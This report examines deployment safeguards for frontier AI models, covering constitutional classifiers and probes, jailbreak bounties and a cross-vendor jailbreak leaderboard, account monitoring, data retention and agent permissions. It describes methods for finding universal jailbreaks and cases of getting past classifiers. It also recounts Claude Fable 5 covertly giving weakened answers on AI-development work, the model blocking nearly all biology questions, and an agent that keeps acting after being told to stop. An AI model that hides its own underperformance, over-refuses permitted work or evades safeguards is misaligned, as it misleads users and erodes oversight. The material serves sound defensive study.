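The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Other laws still govern what armed forces may do, but the developer's own restrictions on such uses depend largely on its contracts.

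### What a developer can verify

Palantir, an American software company, supplies the US military with Maven, a system that helps select targets. Maven reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

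Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such cases, but The Next Web reported that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Two days before the war began, Amodei had publicly ruled out two uses in Anthropic's defence contracts, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If a human chose the target, Claude's involvement probably did not break the rule on weapons, even if the model contributed to a terrible mistake. A developer that does not know what its model did cannot tell whether a customer broke a rule, or correct the model if it was at fault.

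The same problem exists on a smaller scale in ordinary trusted access. A developer can check a passport or a company's registration with some confidence. It has less evidence when an applicant attests to background checks and secure devices, or confirms that the right person authorises every test in advance. It may have almost no evidence of what happens to an answer after a customer copies it into another system.

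Among other contractual restrictions, Anthropic requires customers to get separate approval for security work they do for clients rather than for themselves. A company that ignores this requirement can lose its place in the programme. But Anthropic might not notice, because the code a company submits may look the same whoever owns it.

Keeping records helps enforce restrictions on use, although customers have good reasons to object. By default, Anthropic requires customers using Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, though some already have exemptions. Under a new arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data will stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring will still run on it, but by default the customer's own staff will carry out any human review. This may work well when a single employee misuses the system,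 but it offers less protection if the organisation itself is breaking the rules.

A developer can rely less on customers' promises about how they will use a system by offering a narrower product that limits what they can do. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic would still need to know whether the customer had a right to scan the code.

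### If a similar model is free to download

Restrictions on a closed model do little against someone who can download another model that is nearly as good. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that access controls "fall apart" once capable models are widely available, whether through open-weight releases, leaks of closed models, or equivalents built by other developers.

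Zhuo and colleagues consider attackers who want money and don't care whom they take it from. Such an attacker can try thousands of targets cheaply and profit even if most attempts fail, so a model somewhat worse than the best may be good enough. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, which suggests that any restriction will work against these attackers only for a short time.

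The main reply is that a short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long, and presented Project Glasswing as a way to repair important software first. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The maintainers have fixed both, so attackers cannot use those flaws against an updated computer, whichever model they later download.

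How useful the delay is depends on how quickly people write and install patches. When Anthropic announced the project, many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found had no patch yet. A restricted release can also disadvantage companies outside the programme, which benefit from patches to widely used software but have to find the flaws in their own private code without the best tools. If they still lack access when a comparable open-weight model appears, they will have gained little from the delay.

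The argument is weaker for biology, because vaccines and other defences against new pathogens take longer to prepare than software patches and may not work against every threat. A delay could still give governments time to prepare them, and the possible harm is so great that even a temporary obstacle may be worthwhile.

Zhuo and colleagues would keep some restrictions. They propose that defenders build AI agents capable of attacking systems, confine those agents to audited test environments, and use the findings to train separate agents that can only defend. This would require controls on who could use the attacking agents and where. The dispute is therefore partly about what defenders should do with the time that restrictions give them.

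The objection is also weak against restrictions meant to prevent malfunctions. Duke's doctors had to take a course before they could use Scout, and the course is no less useful because a similar model is available elsewhere. An honest doctor has little reason to avoid the course, unless the approved system becomes so inconvenient that an ordinary chatbot seems easier.

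## Screening requests and answers as they happen

After deciding who may use a model, a provider can still check each request and answer. Safety classifiers do most of the checking, because staff could not read every conversation in time to stop a harmful answer. A classifier runs alongside the model, so the provider can revise it in a few weeks without retraining the model.

### Building a classifier

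Anthropic builds its classifiers from written rules, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution lists permitted subjects as well as restricted ones, because without the permitted list the classifier would block too many harmless questions. In their example on chemical weapons, the restricted list includes buying and purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes naming common medicines and explaining school chemistry.

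To get the thousands of training examples it then needed, the team used a language model without refusal training to write requests on all the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other automated steps translated and paraphrased these examples or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also added harmless requests that contractors had collected. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

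The classifiers are language models fine-tuned to judge text. In the first version, one classifier checked the request before the main model answered. Another checked the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. The system could not retract text that the user had already read, so the classifier had to detect a harmful answer early.

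The team tried many combinations of thresholds on a set of jailbreaks and on collections of mostly ordinary requests, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on one collection of longer conversations by at most half a percentage point.

A classifier of this kind judges what a text is about, so it is better suited to detecting misuse than malfunction. It would not have caught the wrongly added doses at Duke, because a wrong dose does not change the subject of a note.

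### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. The attackers could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The full amount required a single method that worked on all ten and produced at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found one, despite an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of work. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have used it in a product.

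The test uncovered a fault that testing the classifier alone would have missed. After the classifier flagged an answer, the surrounding software could still send participants up to 128 more tokens of it.

The researchers also used a random sample of the attackers' prompts to compare the classifiers with refusal training. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training and about 14% against a model that had it. Adding the classifier that checked requests reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the one that checked answers reduced it to 0.5%. The deployment control stopped far more of these attacks than the model-level fix did, but it was the same strict prototype that refused so much ordinary traffic.

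A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It made the model 23.7% more expensive to run and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

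Anthropic then opened a system guarded by these classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real product it could have responded to the attacks.

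### A cheap check before a costly one

The first version used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so a harmful answer could pass if it looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the request. Attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the two it replaced.

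The team reduced the compute needed by adding a lighter check that runs first. This check only flags exchanges for closer review and never refuses any itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The main classifier then has much less text to process.

In the final design, the cheap check is a linear probe. A language model calculates a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

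p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

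A simple probe performed poorly with ordinary training, so the team made two changes. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also changed how they trained the probe on conversations that begin innocently. Suppose two conversations open with the same chemistry question and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The revised training gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it can rate the opening as harmless and still flag dangerous content that follows.

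When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each stage of the design by attack. Participants again looked for one method that worked on eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries the attackers had sent:

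| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

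The clearest result is that screening now costs less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The evidence on security is more limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions. If they had found one more, the rate would have doubled and the final system would have ranked third of the four. The models, questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

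According to a footnote, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak against the version that used a small classifier and then a large one. Experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a winner therefore shows only that the system was hard for those participants to break in the time they had.

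Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of requests flagged in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the system ran in the background. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design again with updated settings, it refused 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third.

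### How many flags are real

A worked example shows what the fall in the flag rate would mean for a large service. Suppose that 10 million exchanges pass through a service, that 10 of them are harmful, and that the classifier catches all 10:

| | Flag rate of 0.38% | Flag rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful exchanges among them | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges among them | 37,990 | 4,990 |
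| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 500 |

The lower rate means 33,000 fewer harmless exchanges are flagged, which also makes human review more realistic. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 420 hours to read everything flagged at the lower rate, compared with about 3,200 hours at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, 499 of every 500 flags would be false. A single flag may be reason enough to withhold one answer, but it is far too weak a reason to accuse someone of planning an attack.

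The probe does not refuse requests itself because most of the exchanges it flags are harmless. In real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the final score cleared about 99% of those. At that rate, the probe would flag 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges in the same example. If it blocked them all, it would refuse more than half a million harmless exchanges.

A company can count the requests its classifier flags, but it can't count the harmful requests the classifier misses, because nobody knows how many there were in the traffic. When most flags are false alarms, a classifier that catches 5 of 10 harmful requests raises almost as many flags as one that catches all 10. Companies therefore rely on attack tests to estimate what their classifiers miss.

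### Fable 5's cautious launch

Anthropic used much broader classifiers than before when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model could help with real laboratory work and well-funded groups might want that help. It therefore blocked almost all biology questions, including many it knew to be harmless.

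The company calls this a safety margin. A classifier with a wide margin flags some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material.

A wide margin was easier to justify because flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, instead of being refused. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier system's 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, but the new safeguards clearly affected far more people.

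Before the launch, attackers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic said that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them take enough time and resources that it could detect an attacker before the damage became widespread.

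Many users found the safeguards too sensitive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The strongest complaints were about a hidden restriction. If someone asked for help with certain work on building advanced AI models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page technical document and expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

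Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Critics thought Anthropic was keeping its best tool for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling".

Hiding a safeguard has the advantage that attackers can't tell when it has worked, but honest engineers can't tell when it has flagged them by mistake. They might spend days looking for a fault in their own code or build something on bad advice, and they could not report a false positive they didn't know about. Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests of this type now go to an Opus model with a notice, as flagged biology requests do.

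### The June suspension

The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came on 12 June, three days after the launch. It barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the researchers had reached material inside the safety margin and gained only what an attacker could get elsewhere.

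Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it had promised that its safeguards would block such work. It responded by training another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

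The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the commerce secretary reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

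Part of the difficulty was that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. A jailbreak that gets a model to do routine security work would score low on the first measure even if it were easy to use and widely known. A universal jailbreak posted on a public forum could score high on all four.

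### Retuning the biology classifier

Anthropic narrowed the biology restrictions in August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The revision cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% and let Fable 5 interpret a patient's test results or help a student with biology homework.

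This was a large improvement for people asking harmless questions. The effect on security is harder to judge, because the size of the reduction doesn't show whether any of the requests no longer diverted were dangerous. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests a day and the new one diverts 150, a reduction of 85%. If the other 850 are all harmless, the change did no harm, but if two of them come from someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, it may have been a serious mistake.

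Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" flags harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. It has not published the share of harmful biology requests that the classifier misses or the share of harmless ones that it still flags. Attackers might benefit from a precise account of the misses, but less from the rate of false alarms.

Anthropic's documents differ on what counts as a false positive. The August announcement counts harmless requests that fall inside the safety margin as false positives. The technical document for Fable 5.1, a later version, defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which could leave out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. The same document says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger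 than those on Opus 5.

Some false alarms come from text the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. This is sensible because a document could contain a harmful request, but it also means that a nurse who uploads a long report might trigger the biology classifier because of a single paragraph. If the nurse switches back to Fable, the same text may trigger it again.

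Developers who build products on Fable have to set up the switch to a weaker model themselves. Until they do, their users get no answer to flagged requests. To discourage organised attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. It justifies the charge by saying that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but it doesn't give the rates.

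### Four models compared

An attacker blocked by one company can try another. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that had earlier tested some of Anthropic's classifiers, compared leading models from four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations.

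The team tried these on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than half. The survivors faced 24 requests and then 72. The team called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak by random search:

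| Model | Random combinations that were universal, of 1,000 | Expert combinations that were universal, of 500 | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Flaws in the method are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Automated graders classified each attack as a success or a failure. When the team checked 600 of these classifications by hand, it found that the graders had missed about 24% of the real successes but had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher.

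The $14,000 figure is an estimated minimum, and nobody has shown that spending that much would produce a jailbreak for either model. It also applies only to this way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can work better against strong defences. They tested ordinary chat, not agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what it would sell for.

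The test covered each company's whole set of protections, so it cannot separate the effect of classifiers from that of refusal training. FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, and says that companies with weaker protections could copy methods already described in public. Protections do not always improve from one model to the next. Among the expert combinations, SpaceXAI's previous model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall in the random search.

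The ranking also leaves out false alarms, so a model that refused every request would come top. This matters for Fable 5 because FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, when the model was still blocking nearly all biology requests. The result therefore does not show how well the narrower classifier introduced in August would have resisted the same attacks.

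## Watching accounts over time

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. An administrator at the company might ask any one of these questions. Together, the questions look more like preparation for a break-in, although a penetration tester might ask them too.

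An account's history also shows what its users do after a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a technology company in Istanbul that used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude refused several requests and identified one document as political defamation. The users negotiated milder wording and kept building the same platform. A check of only the latest exchange could easily pass the milder request, but an investigator reading the account's full history would see why the wording had changed.

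Stolen API keys are especially hard to spot from single requests. The requests arrive under a paying customer's name, and each one looks ordinary, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A change in how the key is used may reveal the theft. For example, a key that an insurer has used for months to summarise claims might suddenly be used to write code at three in the morning.

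The same records can reveal some malfunctions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. Each action might be harmless by itself, so the fault is visible only in the order of events.

### From a log to a ban

To monitor use, OpenAI by default keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. A customer's app may serve thousands of people through a single account, which makes it hard to identify which user is misusing it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore advises developers to send a safety identifier, a code that stands for the individual user, with each request.

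The next step is to shorten the log, because no team could read all of it. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and the system then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble across the account. This can expose an automated propaganda operation whose individual posts break no rule. But if the summary of an interaction omits a telling detail, the later analysis cannot recover it.

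Investigators then look for links between accounts and activity elsewhere. A French advertising agency ran about 70 news websites that looked independent. They used the same hosting and once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced all the sites to one Claude account. In Bangladesh, a single person rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, using a program that always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. That fixed format helped identify the operation whichever account the person was using.

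A human reviewer can then judge whether the pattern has an innocent explanation. If it doesn't, the provider may warn the user, switch off a particular tool or close the account. Closing an account doesn't stop its owner from opening another, so Anthropic also built detectors for the Bangladeshi operation's habits. If the key was stolen, closing the account would punish the victim, so it is usually better to replace the key.

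The last step is referral, in which Anthropic shares what it finds with social media companies, other AI developers, authorities and sometimes victims. Anthropic can see someone drafting a fake news story but not who reads it on Facebook, and these recipients may be able to stop the parts of an operation that continue without Claude.

### Why harm may come first

Each of these steps takes time, and a pattern cannot appear until the user has made several requests. Attackers may need very little time. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so even a team that reviewed every account daily could have missed it.

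The affiliates also stole AI keys from their victims. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Separately, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups using only stolen keys. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a searchable database of people linked to the political movement. Faster detection could have protected some of the later victims, though it might not have saved the first ones.

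Monitors have more time to detect influence operations because building an audience is slow. AI developers may also see the work earlier than social media companies do, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material.

### How the companies found their cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample. Of the nine influence operations, Anthropic found seven through its own monitoring and investigations and two through outside tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another case that began with a tip. The table shows how far some of these operations had gone:

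| Operation | How the company found it | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | Daily radio broadcasts |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media (Anthropic) | Its own detection systems | Published and broadcast in several countries |
| French agency's fake news sites (Anthropic) | Its own investigation | At least 8,913 articles, with little sign of real readers |
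| Fake news in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Its own investigation | Videos on three social media platforms |
| Political posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | Tip from OpenAI | No real audience |
| Scam network in Cambodia (OpenAI) | Tip from WhatsApp | Possible contact with hundreds of people |

The small audiences do not prove that the bans worked, since many influence operations fail without anyone stopping them. The two operations that reached broadcast audiences already had radio stations or state media to carry their material. In the Cambodian case, the scammers' messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

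In June 2026, Anthropic banned the account of a surveillance company that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the company had used the system's later stages against real people.

Tips matter because each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft reported on the theft of data from hotel guests through compromised WiFi. Anthropic saw the Russian-speaking spies behind such an operation using Claude to develop tools and sort stolen material.

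### What a count of bans leaves out

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more accounts than this, but only these cases had enough detail to study. OpenAI counts networks instead, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported more than 40 since February 2024. The two figures are not comparable, because the Bangladeshi operation would count as 29 accounts or as one network, and a campaign run on stolen keys might add no banned accounts.

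These two figures, like a count of classifier flags, do not show what share of misuse the company caught. A rise in bans could mean that misuse increased, detection improved or the company became stricter.

The banned accounts may also differ from those that escaped detection. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that 67.3% of the 832 accounts had used AI to write malware. If malware is easier to detect than activities such as background research on a target, the share of all attackers who use AI to write malware would be lower.

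Findings of no misuse call for the same caution. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos models in the nine months its September report covers, and it attributes this to their stronger safeguards. That may be the reason, but Fable had been open to the public for only about two of those months.

The company could measure detection better by hiring people to run realistic but harmless imitations of known campaigns, without telling the monitoring team which accounts were theirs. If the team caught 30 out of 50, its detection rate for campaigns of that kind would be 60%. The company could also measure how long each imitation lasted. Reading a random sample of real traffic would work less well for rare harms. If 10 exchanges in 10 million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none.

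Outside tips could provide a second estimate, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose that a company finds 40 operations in a year and outside investigators find 20, of which 10 are also among the company's 40. The company has then caught half of the operations that the outsiders found. If it caught half of all operations, the total would be:

40 × 20 / 10 = 80

This estimate assumes that the two groups find operations independently. Both probably miss the most secretive operations, so the real total would be higher and the company's share lower. To make even this rough estimate, outsiders would need to know how many tips concerned operations the company had already found.

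### Thirty days of records

Monitoring accounts over time requires stored records, but some businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company discards the content of a request after processing it. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 and introduced the 30-day retention rule. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

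By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored data. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and they cannot alter the log that records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

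Many regulated firms accepted this reasoning but still could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that strict rules often govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or confidential financial information. Storing such material with Anthropic would also have required the firms to notify their own customers and change contracts. According to Help Net Security, the firms accepted review but objected to who carried it out.

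Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic has not shown why the period should be 30 days. A longer period would expose slower attacks, but it would also put more confidential data at risk if someone broke into the data store.

### Letting customers hold the logs

In September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in customers' own storage. Customers can also hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of activity for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any alerts to the customer's staff. The service is free, but customers pay for the storage.

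Anthropic planned to phase in the service during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For those customers, the company was therefore giving up, at least temporarily, the kind of monitoring it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of the technical guide by the consultancy Convective, OpenAI began the rollout on 22 September. When a classifier refers an exchange for closer checking, or the system samples one, the software encrypts it and saves it in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert.

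The two approaches differ mainly in what the AI company can do after an alert. OpenAI can decide from the alert whether to act against the customer, who can then appeal and choose to share the underlying records. Anthropic's announcement says that customers take over once they receive an alert, but not what happens if they ignore it. OpenAI therefore has some power over a careless customer, but it may have to act without knowing whether "cyberattack, severe" refers to a crime or an authorised security test.

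CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who said that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank already has a security team that can take this on, but a small firm may have nobody to read the alerts. If most alerts are false alarms, even a diligent employee may stop reading them.

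### When the customer is the only reviewer

The customer is the best reviewer for some alerts. If there is unusual activity on an API key, the customer's staff can check whether the requests came from the company's own computers, ask the employee responsible and replace the key. They can also find out whether a security test was authorized, which an AI company often has no way to verify.

Customers cannot see what is happening to other customers. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole AI keys from one company and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using much the same method each time. If each had received one odd alert, all 30 might have dismissed it. A reviewer who could see all the alerts would have been more likely to recognise a campaign. Automated systems might make the connection instead, but only if customers allowed the provider to compare their data.

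Misuse is harder to handle when it comes from inside the customer's company. A lone dishonest employee may escape if they belong to the security team or are senior enough to stop an investigation. If the company itself is responsible, sending it an alert only reveals that somebody has noticed. The French agency, the Istanbul election company and the surveillance vendor all sold the misuse as part of their business. The large banks that helped to design Anthropic's system are much less likely to behave this way, and regulators watch them. The risk will grow if Anthropic offers the system to companies it knows less well.

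OpenAI's terms include an option called Safety Retention, which lets it withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers have flagged. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, so a customer misusing the model could move the work to another provider before anyone starts reading. The most serious alerts could also go to an independent reviewer who is cleared to read the customer's data but doesn't work for the customer.

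## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Reviewing an account's history can take hours or days, but an agent connected to a payment system can move money in seconds, so deployers also need limits that work before anyone has judged the agent's behaviour. An agent without permission to delete a file cannot delete it, whether the attempt comes from a malfunction, a jailbreak or a stolen login. Security engineers were setting such limits for people and ordinary software long before language models existed.

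### Permissions, isolation and networks

A language model only produces text. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a request to use an email tool, and ordinary software carries it out. A deployer can put a check between the request and the action. Nothing the model writes can override or change this check, as long as the check runs in separate software that none of the agent's tools can alter.

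The most basic limit is least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task needs. An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything the employee can, which is often far more than the task requires. *Baseline Security Controls*, a list from the American research organisation RAND, recommends giving each application its own access token and restricting which internal services a language model can reach. With separate tokens, a company can cut off one faulty agent without disturbing the others.

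Agents that write code also need somewhere to run it. A sandbox keeps the agent's programs away from the company's other systems by running them in an isolated computing environment, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). An agent can misuse any password or API key stored in its sandbox, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises organisations that test Anthropic's models to keep API keys outside it. For example, a small program outside the sandbox can add the key to each permitted request.

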